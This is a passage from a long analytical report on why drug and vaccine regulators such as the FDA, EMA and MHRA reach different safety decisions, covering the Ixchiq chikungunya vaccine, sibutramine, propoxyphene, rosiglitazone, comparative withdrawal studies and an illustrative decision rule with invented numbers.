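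Europe tightened its rules in 2026. In March EMA (2026) added to the product information that healthy young adults had also had serious side effects such as aseptic meningitis, a non-bacterial inflammation of the membranes around the brain. This supports Prasad's suspicion that the vaccine could also harm people who were neither old nor sick, although there was little evidence for it in August 2025. On June 25 EMA limited the vaccine to people aged 12 or over at high risk of infection (*Summary of opinion (post authorisation)*, 2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Anwendung des Chikungunyaimpfstoffs Ixchiq auf Personen mit hohem Infektionsrisiko beschränken* (2026) cites aseptic meningitis among the reasons. Apart from the minimum age, the new limit is almost the same as the rule FDA adopted on August 6, 2025, and abandoned 16 days later.

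Britain went further, in stages. MHRA's *Lay Summary IXCHIQ powder and solvent for solution for injection* says that Britain first licensed the vaccine by relying on EMA's assessment. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* says that the agency's advisers had restricted its use in people aged 65 or over before it went on sale there in June 2025. In February, MHRA (2026) limited it to adults under 60 and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Those rules would have excluded the 55-year-old in Prasad's memorandum.

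In October the MHRA revoked the licence. According to its *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026), the benefits "for UK travellers" no longer outweighed the risks. The MHRA advises travellers to consider another vaccine or avoid mosquito bites. Earlier limits had restricted the vaccine to fairly healthy adults under 60, who face the least danger from it but also gain the least. In the FDA's table, vaccinating people under 65 for a short trip to an outbreak prevents only 7 hospitalisations per 100,000, compared with 21 reported serious events.

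Valneva (2026) disagreed with the British decision, saying it rested on known safety data, but did not appeal because sales to British travellers were so low. It also noted that Canada had reviewed similar data and kept the vaccine on sale with updated product information. Differences in exposure to the virus fit the split between Britain and the EU well, since only the EU had to consider residents of places like Réunion. They do not explain the split between Britain and Canada, because Canadians also need the vaccine mainly for travel.

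The vaccine remains licensed in Brazil, where a pilot programme had vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 by October 2026. Valneva reported no new safety problem there. At the earlier rate of 1 in 4,708, a group that size would produce about 13 serious reports, so the company's statement could be true even if there were a fair number of cases of the kinds already known.

The studies that could show whether Ixchiq prevents disease have been slow to start, and the halts have hindered them. An observational study on Réunion struggled to enrol people in 2025 because France had stopped vaccinating those aged 65 or over. When the FDA revoked the licence, it also released Valneva from the studies it had required, although the EU still requires a randomised trial. The company's latest result, from November 2026, is that 94 per cent of 221 adults still had protective levels of antibodies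 five years after one dose, according to ABC Color's *Vacuna contra el chikunguña mantiene anticuerpos cinco años después* (2026). Whether those levels protect people depends on whether regulators chose the right threshold before 2023, which longer antibody testing cannot show.

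## How often regulators split and how soon they converge

The six products described so far are well known partly because regulators disagreed about them, so they cannot show how common disagreement is. Several research teams have compared withdrawals and warnings across many drugs and countries. Most did not check whether regulators had truly split, so their counts include many other kinds of difference.

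Regulators rarely withdraw drugs for safety reasons. *Drug safety: withdrawn medications are only part of the picture* (Rawson, 2016) put these withdrawals at about 2 per cent of approved drugs in developed countries. Even if regulators split over half of them, the splits would involve only one approved drug in a hundred. But once one country has withdrawn a drug, others quite often keep it.

### Counting withdrawals

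Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and reference books for prescription medicines withdrawn from any market because of side effects. They found 462, of which 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country.

This may overstate how often regulators disagree, because the researchers did not count the countries where each product had been on sale. A drug sold only in Italy can be withdrawn only there, yet it counts the same as a drug that Italy banned and nine neighbours kept. The researchers also found significantly fewer withdrawals in Africa than on other continents, but some drugs may have stayed on sale there because nobody reviewed them, not because a regulator decided to keep them. They cite a World Health Organization estimate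 that 39 per cent of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines.

An earlier study by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), comes closer to counting splits. It covered 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew at least partly because of deaths. At least 16 of them, about one in six, stayed on sale in some countries after two or more others had withdrawn them. One was metamizole, a painkiller that can destroy white blood cells. The first reported death was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a new label.

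Comparisons between two countries can be more precise, because researchers can check whether both had approved a drug. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, asked why over twice as many new prescription drugs left the British market for safety reasons as left the American one between 1971 and 1992. They interviewed regulators and industry scientists, used files that outsiders had never seen, and tested five explanations:

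- Britain simply approved more drugs
- companies took their less safe drugs to Britain first
- British regulators were better at spotting harm after approval
- FDA was so slow that it could learn from trouble in Europe
- FDA's stricter reviews kept unsafe drugs out

They concluded that the strict reviews were the main reason. The FDA had never approved many of the drugs that Britain later had to remove, so the two countries had mostly disagreed about which drugs to approve. On this account Britain was the laxer regulator, though the withdrawal count alone would make it look stricter.

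A follow-up, *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020), found a different pattern for 1993 to 2004, which includes the troglitazone case. Safety withdrawals in the United States rose sharply, and drugs that Britain withdrew were much more likely than before to stay on the American market. The study attributes both changes to political reforms that made the FDA more permissive in approving drugs and interpreting safety signals.

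Part of the increase could have come from FDA approving more of the drugs that Britain sold. The two regulators would then have had more drugs to disagree about, even if FDA was no more reluctant to withdraw them than before. The researchers also reconstructed the history of individual decisions, which is better evidence of a change in attitude than the counts.

Bindel and Seifert searched European records for 166 drugs that had left the American market between 1955 and 2026. They classed 78 as withdrawn by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by their manufacturers. Twenty-seven were on sale in at least one EU country, and 25 of those were still off the American market. Another 130 appeared in none of the European records.

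Those 130 can't be counted as agreement, because the records don't show whether a European regulator judged each drug's safety. A European regulator may have banned the drug for the same reason as FDA, or refused to approve it. But the company may never have applied in Europe, or may have stopped selling an old drug there because better ones had replaced it, and in either case no European regulator judged its safety. EMA has existed only since 1995, and its list leaves out drugs that had only national licences, probably including troglitazone.

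Not all of the 27 drugs still on sale in Europe are splits, either. FDA had withdrawn only 15 of the 25 that remain off the American market. Companies had discontinued the other ten, perhaps because the drugs no longer made money. A drug may also be on sale in only one member state, or for a different illness. That leaves about 15 possible splits among FDA's 78 withdrawals, or roughly one in five. Even this figure is uncertain, because the paper misclassified Vioxx and may have misclassified other drugs.

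Some differences run the other way. Alosetron and tegaserod, two drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, left the American market over serious side effects and later returned for women only. No EU country has approved either.

### Counting warnings

Warnings are far more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more decisions to compare. Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, looked at 185 new medicines that the EU had approved between 2001 and 2010. They found 95 safety letters to doctors and withdrawal notices on the websites of the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators. Only 20 of these appeared on all four sites, and 16 appeared on just one.

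Some of this inconsistency comes from Spain's regulator, which had posted something about 21 medicines, while each of the other three had done so for 44 to 50. The count also leaves out cases where all four regulators agreed that no letter was necessary. When the researchers instead counted two regulators as agreeing if both had posted something about a medicine or both had posted nothing, each pair agreed on 83 to 96 per cent of the 185 medicines.

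The four countries agreed even more closely on withdrawals. Five of the 95 items were withdrawals, and all four regulators reported three of them. Three regulators reported the fourth, a drug never sold in France. Only France and Britain reported the fifth, the sepsis drug Xigris, but its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew it worldwide in 2011. So the countries seem to have differed only in what they posted. But five cases are few, and the sample just misses pioglitazone, which the EU had licensed in 2000.

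Regulators without a common licensing system differ more. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,441 warnings issued by regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States from 2007 to 2016. The warnings covered 680 risks, each linked to a particular drug. Britain issued warnings for 52 per cent of the risks involving drugs it had approved, Canada for 50 per cent, the United States for 41 per cent and Australia for 30 per cent, according to *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory* (Brennan, 2019).

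*Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health* (Bhasale, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2021) reported that, for drugs approved in all four countries studied, all four regulators warned about only 40 of 573 risks, or 7 per cent. Australia issued so few warnings that this figure could hardly have exceeded about 30 per cent. If each regulator had chosen its warnings at random, at its own usual rate, all four would have warned about the same risks roughly 3 per cent of the time, so the actual figure is not much better than chance.

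Gerald Dal Pan, who directed FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, objected that the study did not explain in detail how it identified warnings, and that some regulators issue several kinds of warning. Regulators communicate new risks mainly through label changes, which the study did not count. A regulator that only updated a label would therefore appear to have ignored the risk. This serious weakness means the 7 per cent figure is a better measure of how regulators publicise risks than of what they believe about them.

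Even when all four regulators warned about the same harm, they did not always describe it the same way. *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines* compared 160 such warnings, 40 from each regulator. For at least 11 of the 40 harms, either only one regulator mentioned deaths or only one left them out.

Agreement can also be misleading, because some regulators follow others. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* (Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta, 2026) examined 153 Peruvian and Chilean notices about side effects and found that both countries relied mainly on FDA alerts. If the FDA, Peru and Chile all warn about a drug, that may amount to one assessment of the evidence rather than three.

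### The evidence behind withdrawals

Most withdrawals have rested on weak evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues recorded the best evidence available before the first withdrawal of each of their 462 products. For 330 products (71 per cent), that evidence was case reports, which their grading system puts in the same category as case-control studies. Only 33 products had evidence from randomised trials or systematic reviews. For the rest, it was other studies of patients, animal experiments or reasoning about how the drug worked.

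The evidence behind withdrawals has improved. Case reports were the best evidence for 85 per cent of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64 per cent of those from the 1990s, and 35 per cent of those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 products. Regulators still use spontaneous reports, but now more often have other studies as well. In their study of deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues cite a review of 11 products withdrawn between 1999 and 2001, in which spontaneous reports supported eight withdrawals and randomised trials only two. In another review, of 19 products withdrawn between 2002 and 2011, case reports contributed to 18 withdrawals and trials to 12.

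These studies cannot show whether regulators split less when the evidence is better, because they cover only drugs withdrawn in at least one country and do not compare the evidence in split cases with the evidence in unanimous ones. Regulators split over rosiglitazone even though it had more trial data than almost any of these drugs.

### What the second regulator waits for

Some splits end when the second regulator also removes the drug. That happened twice in 2010, with the diet pill sibutramine and the painkiller dextropropoxyphene, and Europe acted first both times.

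Abbott sold sibutramine as Meridia in the United States and Reductil in Europe. In SCOUT, a trial of about 10,000 overweight people at high risk of heart disease, 11.4 per cent of those on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 10.0 per cent of those on placebo. On January 21, 2010, the EMA recommended suspending sibutramine. The same day, the FDA told people with a history of cardiovascular disease not to take it, but left it on sale for everyone else.

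FDA had a reasonable argument for waiting. Most people in SCOUT already had heart disease, and the labels advised such patients against taking the drug, so the trial was weaker evidence about the people who were supposed to take it. EMA replied, in effect, that overweight people often have a raised risk of heart disease anyway, and that the drug did not help them lose much weight. FDA wanted to see the full trial report and consult its advisers in public. In September the advisers split eight to eight on whether to remove the drug. On October 8 Abbott withdrew it at FDA's request. FDA took eight and a half months to reach nearly the same conclusion as EMA, from a fuller analysis of the same trial.

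Regulators took longer to converge on dextropropoxyphene, a weak opioid sold in the United States since 1957 as propoxyphene, under names such as Darvon. According to Agence Europe (2009), some European countries had already banned it by 2007, when the European Commission asked for a review to bring the rest into line. In June 2009 EMA concluded that the drug worked no better than other painkillers and that too many people were dying of overdoses. *European Medicines Agency recommends withdrawal of dextropropoxyphene-containing medicines* explains that the withdrawal would be gradual so that patients could switch safely to other treatments.

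FDA's advisers had voted 14 to 12 against keeping the drug on sale that January, but they wanted more information about its effects on the heart. In July FDA kept it on the market, added a boxed warning about overdoses and told the manufacturer, Xanodyne, to study those effects, as Medical News Today reported. The study found that the drug disturbed the heart's electrical activity, according to BioCentury's *Darvon regulatory update* (2010). On November 19, 2010, nearly 17 months after EMA's recommendation, FDA asked companies to withdraw the drug because it could seriously harm the heart even at normal doses.

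The two agencies reached the same outcome for different reasons. EMA objected mainly to the harm from overdoses. FDA had long held that the benefits outweighed the risks at recommended doses, and it changed its position only when a new danger appeared at those doses. It had taken the same approach to triazolam. The agencies never settled whether overdose deaths alone justified withdrawing the drug.

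The heart study at least gave FDA a definite result to wait for. According to the Pink Sheet's *Propoxyphene Marketing Halted By FDAAA-Required QT Safety Study*, propoxyphene was the first drug to leave the market because of a safety study required under the 2007 law that strengthened FDA's powers. The study also filled a gap in the evidence, since FDA had approved the drug in 1957 without the heart tests that every new drug now needs. But while FDA waited, Americans still faced the overdose risk that had persuaded EMA to act. FDA had received two requests to remove the drug since 1978, according to PR Newswire.

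In both cases the second regulator had said what further evidence it wanted, and acted within weeks or months of getting it. Two cases do not establish a rule, and both were chosen from splits that ended, which makes convergence look more likely than it is. Britain and the United States still differ on triazolam, 35 years after Britain suspended it. By contrast, among the four EU regulators that Zeitoun and colleagues studied, the median gap between the first and last to post the same communication was 13 days. Those communications were mostly letters rather than withdrawals, but the regulators also had a common procedure for deciding what to do.

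### Do shared data and regular calls reduce splits?

FDA and its European counterparts have exchanged confidential information since 2003, according to the Center for Biosimilars. In a later commitment that FDA published, EMA and the European Commission promise to protect the unpublished material FDA sends them, which can include commercial secrets and internal pre-decision documents. FDA can choose whether to send such material, and the commitment creates no legal rights or obligations. It also limits the information, particularly trade secrets, that EMA can pass on to national regulators.

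The agencies also hold regular calls about drug safety through a group called the pharmacovigilance cluster. EMA dates the group to 2013, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA and FDA to start monthly transatlantic drug safety teleconferences* (2014) reported the launch of its monthly calls the following February. Canada and Japan first joined as observers and are now full members. Britain is not a standing member.

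EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Cluster* (2026) describes how the calls work. The agencies propose topics the week before and normally discuss up to six in a call of up to two hours. They tell each other about emerging safety concerns and any action they expect to take, before they decide or publish anything. They can also add urgent topics at short notice, arrange separate calls on difficult cases and exchange assessment reports. A regulator can therefore learn that another is about to suspend a drug, and why, in time to examine the same evidence.

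Officials have not claimed that this makes decisions uniform. When the calls began, an EMA spokeswoman said they would help the agencies understand each other's thinking, but that each would still follow its own law. Dal Pan wrote in 2019 that the main purpose of sharing information was to clarify the reasons for different decisions, not to harmonise the decisions. EMA has since become more ambitious, and says on its *Cluster activities* page, revised in July 2026, that such groups support "greater convergence and harmonisation of regulatory decision-making".

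There is little evidence that they do. *NASEM Committee Calls to Expand Agreements Between Drug Regulators* (Brennan, 2019) reports that a committee of the US National Academies recommended in 2019 that regulators share more unredacted information, but the committee's stated aim was to reduce duplicated work. The counts of warnings do not help much. Zeitoun and colleagues stopped collecting data in April 2013, before the calls began, and Perry and colleagues covered 2007 to 2016, so the calls were running for only the last three years of their study. Comparing the warnings from those three years with the earlier ones would be a start, though many other things changed in the same period.

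The individual cases show that contact between regulators is not enough to prevent a split. FDA and EMA were talking closely before they split over rosiglitazone in 2010, and the monthly calls had been running for more than a decade when the agencies split over Ixchiq. But the cases cannot show how many splits the calls have prevented. If one agency persuaded another to change its mind before either announced a decision, the public would probably never know, because the discussions are confidential.

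## What explains the splits

Two regulators can read the same studies, talk every month and still decide differently, because they weigh more than the evidence of harm. Under a simple decision rule that includes the other factors, a regulator should stop a product when the probability that it causes a harm, multiplied by the size of that harm and by how much each case matters, exceeds the product's benefit over the next-best option.

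### The rule with invented numbers

Suppose regulators in three countries have read the same file on a drug that prevents strokes but may also cause liver failure. All three think there is a 40 per cent probability that it does, and that if so, it causes 50 cases a year among every 100,000 users. They therefore expect 0.4 × 50, or 20, cases a year per 100,000 users.

In Country A the only alternative is an old drug, and the new one prevents 30 more strokes a year per 100,000 users. The regulator considers a case of liver failure exactly as bad as a stroke. It keeps the new drug on sale because the 20 cases of liver failure are fewer than the 30 strokes prevented.

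Country B has a better alternative, so the drug prevents only 10 more strokes than that alternative would. Since 20 is more than 10, the regulator withdraws the drug.

Country C has the same old alternative as Country A, but its regulator considers a case of liver failure twice as bad as a stroke, perhaps because it feels more responsible for an injury from a medicine it licensed than for a stroke it failed to prevent. It therefore counts the 20 expected cases as 40 strokes, which is more than 30, and also stops the drug.

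| Invented example, per 100,000 users a year | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the drug causes liver failure | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cases of liver failure if it does | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Strokes that one case counts as | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm, in strokes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Extra strokes prevented | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Decision | Keep | Stop | Stop |
| Probability above which the regulator stops the drug | 60% | 20% | 30% |

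The last row shows the possible effects of new evidence. All three regulators would stop the drug if a study raised the probability to 80 per cent, and keep it if a study lowered the probability to 10 per cent. Between 20 and 60 per cent, they would still disagree, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

Studying the harm would not settle some disagreements, because the decision also depends on how much better the drug is than the alternative. If the alternative worked just as well, even a slight suspicion that the drug caused liver failure would justify stopping it. If the drug prevented 60 more strokes than the alternative, Country A's regulator would keep it even if it were certain that the drug caused liver failure.

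The rule covers only keeping or stopping the drug, but regulators can also restrict its use. Suppose one user in ten in Country B belongs to a group in which the drug prevents 100 more strokes per 100,000 people, while everyone else gains nothing. The average benefit is still 10 per 100,000, but a regulator that could identify that group would keep the drug for them alone.

The rule also assumes that regulators act on a probability, but some want proof. A regulator that withdrew the drug only if it was 95 per cent sure of the harm would keep it in all three countries, while one that kept the drug only if it was 95 per cent sure of its safety would withdraw it in all three. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (Mahlich, Riou and Verry, 2023) describes the two mistakes a regulator can make at the approval stage as approving a drug that is worse than its comparator and rejecting a better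 one because the data are immature. After approval, the equivalent mistakes are keeping a harmful drug and removing a good one. A regulator will demand more evidence before risking the mistake it fears more.

### Seven explanations and six cases

The table below tests seven explanations against the main split in each case. The split is between Britain and the United States for triazolam and troglitazone, between the EU and the United States for rosiglitazone and Ixchiq, and between France and EMA for pioglitazone. For the AstraZeneca vaccine, it is between the European countries that stopped using it and those that continued. "Partly" means that an explanation accounts for some of the difference, and "unclear" means that there is too little evidence to judge.

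| Explanation | Triazolam | Troglitazone | Rosiglitazone | Pioglitazone | AstraZeneca | Ixchiq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tools | Fails | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Available alternatives | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fits | Unclear |
| Who is exposed | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fits | Partly |
| How doubt is resolved | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits |
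| Political pressure or recent scandal | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company's own choice | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Other regulators' example | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly | Fails |

Regulators prefer to explain the splits by differences in their legal tools. Scrip's *US/EU Avandia decisions varied because of "toolbox", says FDA expert* reports that an FDA expert attributed the rosiglitazone split to each agency's "toolbox", and Pink Sheet's *FDA, EMA Decisions On Avandia Reflect The Power Of REMS* gave much the same explanation. But legal tools explain little in the other cases. FDA could have asked Upjohn to withdraw triazolam, and every EU country had the emergency power that France used against pioglitazone. FDA was able to move fast against Ixchiq because it could suspend a vaccine immediately, but it had the same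 power 16 days earlier, when it chose a warning.

Agencies with similar tools also use them differently. The FDA and EMA can both approve a drug early if the company promises more data later. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared 21 uses of cancer drugs for which the agencies had largely the same evidence. In 12 cases only one agency chose early approval, while in four both did.

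Differences in alternatives and exposure together explain the later AstraZeneca decisions well. Denmark and Norway had few infections and other vaccines on the way, so this vaccine offered little extra benefit there. These differences explain the splits over diabetes drugs less well, because patients on both sides of each split had much the same illness and could take much the same other pills. France had no better alternatives to pioglitazone than its neighbours did, but its experts thought more highly of those alternatives, or less highly of pioglitazone. They agreed with EMA that the cancer risk was small, so a different attitude to uncertainty about the harm explains only part of that split.

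Companies' choices contributed to one split, in 1997, when Glaxo stopped selling troglitazone in Britain and Warner-Lambert kept selling it in America. Such choices have a far greater effect on which drugs a country has in the first place. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 American approvals of drugs for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of that period, EMA had not authorised 271 of them, but it had refused only nine. By ruling out other causes, the researchers concluded that companies had never applied to EMA for most of the rest. Anyone who compared only the lists of available drugs would wrongly count hundreds of disagreements between regulators.

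Political pressure is difficult to test because it can push either way. *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill (Update)* (Perrone, 2010) reported that critics saw the rosiglitazone decision as a test of FDA's new leaders, who had promised to be tougher after earlier safety failures. Senate investigators had also spent months attacking the drug and its maker. If such pressure had decided the matter, FDA should have been the agency that removed rosiglitazone. For triazolam, Abraham and Sheppard thought the media, the threat of lawsuits and deregulatory politics were unlikely causes, and pointed instead to the agencies' internal organisation. Yet their other article on the drug lists the growth of a lighter-touch state as one of six factors, so even specialists who studied the case have not settled how much politics mattered.

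One regulator's example can add countries to its side of a split, as when Denmark's pause spread across Europe in March 2021. It cannot start the split, because some regulator has to decide first.

### Why "how doubt is resolved" fits so well

One explanation fits five cases and part of the sixth. That fit is somewhat suspicious, because most of the evidence for the explanation is the decisions it is meant to explain. If a regulator stops a drug on weak evidence, observers call the regulator precautionary, then cite its precaution as the reason it stopped the drug. To avoid this circularity, an explanation has to predict the same regulator's next decision.

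Attitudes to doubt explain the splits poorly at the level of whole agencies. EMA was strict about rosiglitazone but lenient about pioglitazone ten months later. FDA was the more lenient agency over triazolam, troglitazone and rosiglitazone, but the stricter one over Ixchiq. Two FDA offices disagreed over rosiglitazone for three years. These attitudes seem to vary by official and committee, and to change when those people are replaced.

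Better evidence comes from a different kind of decision, made before drugs reach the market. FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme and EMA's PRIME scheme both give extra help to companies developing promising drugs. *Considering Global Development* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) was written by staff of the two agencies, who could read both sets of internal files. They found 151 drugs whose developers had applied to both programmes for the same use. The agencies agreed on 93 and split on 58.

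| Main reason for the 58 splits | Drugs |
|---|---|
| The agencies read the same data differently | 34 |
| The programmes had different rules | 13 |
| The companies submitted different data | 7 |
| Patients had different alternatives | 4 |

Differences in rules and alternatives, the reasons officials like to give in public, explain 17 of the 58. Different readings of the same data explain 34, but Hanaizi and colleagues reached that number by elimination and found no pattern in those cases. The data were also preliminary, which leaves more room for judgement than a file on a drug that millions of people have taken. The pattern was similar at the next stage, though. Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions* (2019) reports that when FDA and EMA disagreed about full approvals between 2014 and 2016, it was mainly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy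 from the same data or because companies had sent them different data.

Nobody has done the same for withdrawals, although FDA and EMA staff could do it with the files they already exchange.

### Industry, culture or circumstance

If regulators resolve doubt differently, something must make them do so. Scholars and officials have offered three main accounts.

Abraham and Davis explain the splits by regulators' relations with the companies they regulate. Their book, which brings together decades of their research, sets out several theories of this kind. Under capture theory, an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it was meant to control. Under corporate bias theory, which they favour, companies have privileged access to government from the start, and officials treat commercial success as one of their own goals. In *Distributing the Benefit of the Doubt*, Abraham studied benoxaprofen,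 an arthritis drug that damaged the liver and kidneys, and concluded that industry and government scientists in both Britain and America gave its maker an enormous benefit of the doubt. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* interprets FDA's more permissive decisions after 1992 as support for corporate bias theory, and recommends that both countries return to the way FDA worked before 1992.

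Plenty of evidence shows that companies try to influence regulators. Cohen reports that respected diabetes specialists contacted a member of EMA's committee to urge approval of rosiglitazone, calling it a "wonder drug". The member had never experienced such an approach before. In *FDA's Decision Not to Take Diabetes Drug Avandia Off the Market*, Wolfe accused FDA of having "caved to industry pressure" when it kept the drug on the market in 2010.

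But this kind of influence can more easily explain why regulators are lenient than why they split. GSK wanted to keep selling rosiglitazone on both continents and succeeded on only one. For influence to explain that, FDA must have been closer to GSK than EMA was. History gives little support for this kind of explanation. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation* (Ceccoli 2002) describes British drug control as largely informal and American control as centralised, and traces the difference to relations between business and government. Britain was nonetheless the one that banned triazolam and refused to readmit troglitazone, although one would expect an informal system to be kinder to companies.

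A second possible explanation is that countries differ in their attitudes to paternalism and free choice. Mahlich and colleagues argue that American and British regulators follow a liberal tradition going back to Adam Smith and leave more decisions to patients, while continental regulators follow Hegel in trusting the state to decide. They cite drugs tested only in single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Of 44 such applications to both agencies between 1999 and 2014, FDA rejected one and EMA nine. In the fast-track data, EMA was also stricter in 23 of the 34 cases where the two agencies interpreted the same data differently, although chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in 17.

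The pattern is less clear among the bodies that advise health systems on which drugs are worth buying. Between 2011 and 2019, England's body recommended 83 per cent of the drugs with single-arm trials, Canada's 67 per cent, Germany's 59 per cent, Australia's 53 per cent and France's 37 per cent. If the pattern held, Australia would have been above Germany. Mahlich and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

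The six cases fit this hypothesis poorly. FDA's decision to let informed patients keep taking rosiglitazone fits perfectly, and Britain's decision to continue with the AstraZeneca vaccine appears to fit. But Britain banned triazolam against the advice of a European committee, Britain's advisers voted unanimously to withdraw rosiglitazone, and Britain revoked Ixchiq's licence while EMA left the choice to doctors. The hypothesis also predicts that EMA became more paternalistic after Britain left the EU. Ixchiq is only one case, but EMA was more lenient there than the supposedly liberal American and British regulators.

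*New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) uses a broader idea of culture, which includes a country's medical habits, politics and patients' expectations. Lexchin examined 15 new drugs that failed to win approval in Canada between 2015 and 2022, one of which succeeded on a second attempt. FDA had approved seven of the 15 and EMA six, sometimes on similar information. He infers that regulatory culture may have influenced the decisions because data, timing and intended use could not explain them all, so "culture" here covers whatever those factors leave unexplained. He also assumes that regulators ignore how common a disease is and what other treatments exist, which is difficult to reconcile with the four fast-track splits that resulted from differences in the alternatives.

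Regulators usually attribute the splits to different circumstances. EMA's Hans-Georg Eichler told Perrone that the agencies worked in "different health care environments", under different laws and from different starting points. This clearly explains Denmark's decision to drop the AstraZeneca vaccine. The explanation is least convincing where the circumstances were most alike, as with pioglitazone in France and the rest of the EU.

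### What evidence would tell these accounts apart?

If closeness to industry causes splits, regulators should be gentler with companies from their own country. The six cases provide a crude test. The American company Upjohn kept triazolam on the American market but lost the British one. Britain continued to use the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca's vaccine when much of Europe stopped, and the EU was more lenient than America towards the French company Valneva. Rosiglitazone is a counterexample, because Britain's advisers wanted the British company GSK's drug withdrawn while the FDA kept it. The other two cases are of little use here, since each regulator handling troglitazone was dealing with a company from its own country, and pioglitazone came from Japan. Three cases that fit and one that doesn't are far too few to show favouritism, especially as Britain had other reasons to continue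 with the vaccine.

A larger sample would help, but researchers would have to compare decisions on drugs that both regulators had reviewed. Ding and colleagues found that the odds of winning EMA approval with rare-disease status were 1.69 times as high for drugs from EU companies as for those from American ones. That could mean favouritism, or just that companies apply first in the market they know best.

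If culture explains the splits, an agency with a paternalistic tradition should lean towards removal whatever the drug and whoever is in charge. Culture would be a poor explanation if the agency's decisions changed sharply with a new director, and FDA's two decisions on Ixchiq in August 2025 look more like such a change.

If national circumstances explain the splits, a regulator should change its decision when its own circumstances change. Britain raised its age limit for the AstraZeneca vaccine as infections fell and other vaccines arrived, but the estimated clot risk had also risen, which may also explain the decision.

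An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers could give experts from several agencies the same file on a fictional drug, and randomly vary the company's nationality, the available alternatives and the patients who would take it. The experts would first estimate the probability and size of the harm, then say whether they would stop the drug. Different estimates would suggest that they read the data differently, while similar estimates followed by different decisions would suggest that they weigh the harm differently. The experiment would probably understate the influence of industry, because no company would be lobbying the experts.

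### Does a split show that one regulator was wrong?

There is a good argument that when regulators split on a drug, one country's patients are often worse off because of their regulator's decision. If two countries have similar patients and the same alternative treatments, the drug's benefits cannot outweigh its harms in only one of them, unless people there value health differently. Troglitazone is the best example, because the FDA eventually adopted Britain's position.

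Lexchin gives a less certain example. The maker of the diet drug lorcaserin withdrew its Canadian application in 2018 because it could not answer the regulator's questions about the data. The drug left the American market for safety reasons 32 months later. Canada's regulator may have foreseen the danger, but it published too little about its questions for anyone to tell.

Yet each of the three regulators in the invented example applied the rule correctly to its own alternatives and values, and a bad outcome would not prove any of them wrong. If the drug turns out to cause liver failure, Country A will have 50 cases in exchange for 30 prevented strokes, and its regulator will look foolish. But the probability of that was 40 per cent, so the drug was more likely to prevent the strokes without causing any liver failure.

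Careful regulators are also most likely to split when a decision is close. If the expected harm is 29 and the benefit 30, a slight difference in judgement can put two agencies on opposite sides, and on the best estimates neither choice is much worse for patients than the other. Pioglitazone was probably such a case, but troglitazone was not, because the FDA badly misjudged the danger that remained after testing.

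Agreement between regulators is no more proof of sound judgment than disagreement is. The FDA and EMA both allowed rosiglitazone to become a best-seller without knowing what it did to the heart. Abraham and Sheppard argue that trust in the drug industry may have slowed both British and American regulators in finding the flaws in Upjohn's data on triazolam.

A more useful question is therefore which step of a decision was mistaken and whether the mistake changed the outcome. The FDA kept troglitazone on sale because it wrongly trusted liver tests. Britain underestimated the clot risk in March 2021, but the error made no difference for the older people it was mostly vaccinating, because continuing was right for them anyway.

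### Facts and acceptable risk

More data can settle a disagreement about facts, but not one about how much risk is acceptable. Data can sometimes make the disagreement about risk irrelevant, as a probability of 80 per cent would in the invented example.

Regulators split on troglitazone largely because they disagreed about whether liver tests worked, and more evidence ended the split. They soon agreed on the main facts about the AstraZeneca vaccine but still set different age limits because their circumstances differed.

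Rosiglitazone shows most clearly that regulators can remain split even when they no longer dispute the facts. In *Rosiglitazone: a European regulatory perspective* (2010), Blind, Dunder and colleagues, European regulators writing in a personal capacity, called the evidence of cardiovascular risk sometimes conflicting and not unequivocal, but said it "ultimately could not be refuted". In a memorandum for FDA, quoted by Cardiovascular Business, Janet Woodcock described the evidence in almost the same way, so the regulators probably thought the risk about equally likely to be real.

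The EMA and FDA differed over rosiglitazone's benefit. In 2008 the EMA's expert advisers thought the drug still had a small and shrinking place in treatment. By July 2010 they could find no benefit that pioglitazone lacked, according to Blind and colleagues. Without one, any risk that could not be ruled out was enough to stop the drug. The FDA allowed for individual patients who might have nothing else to take.

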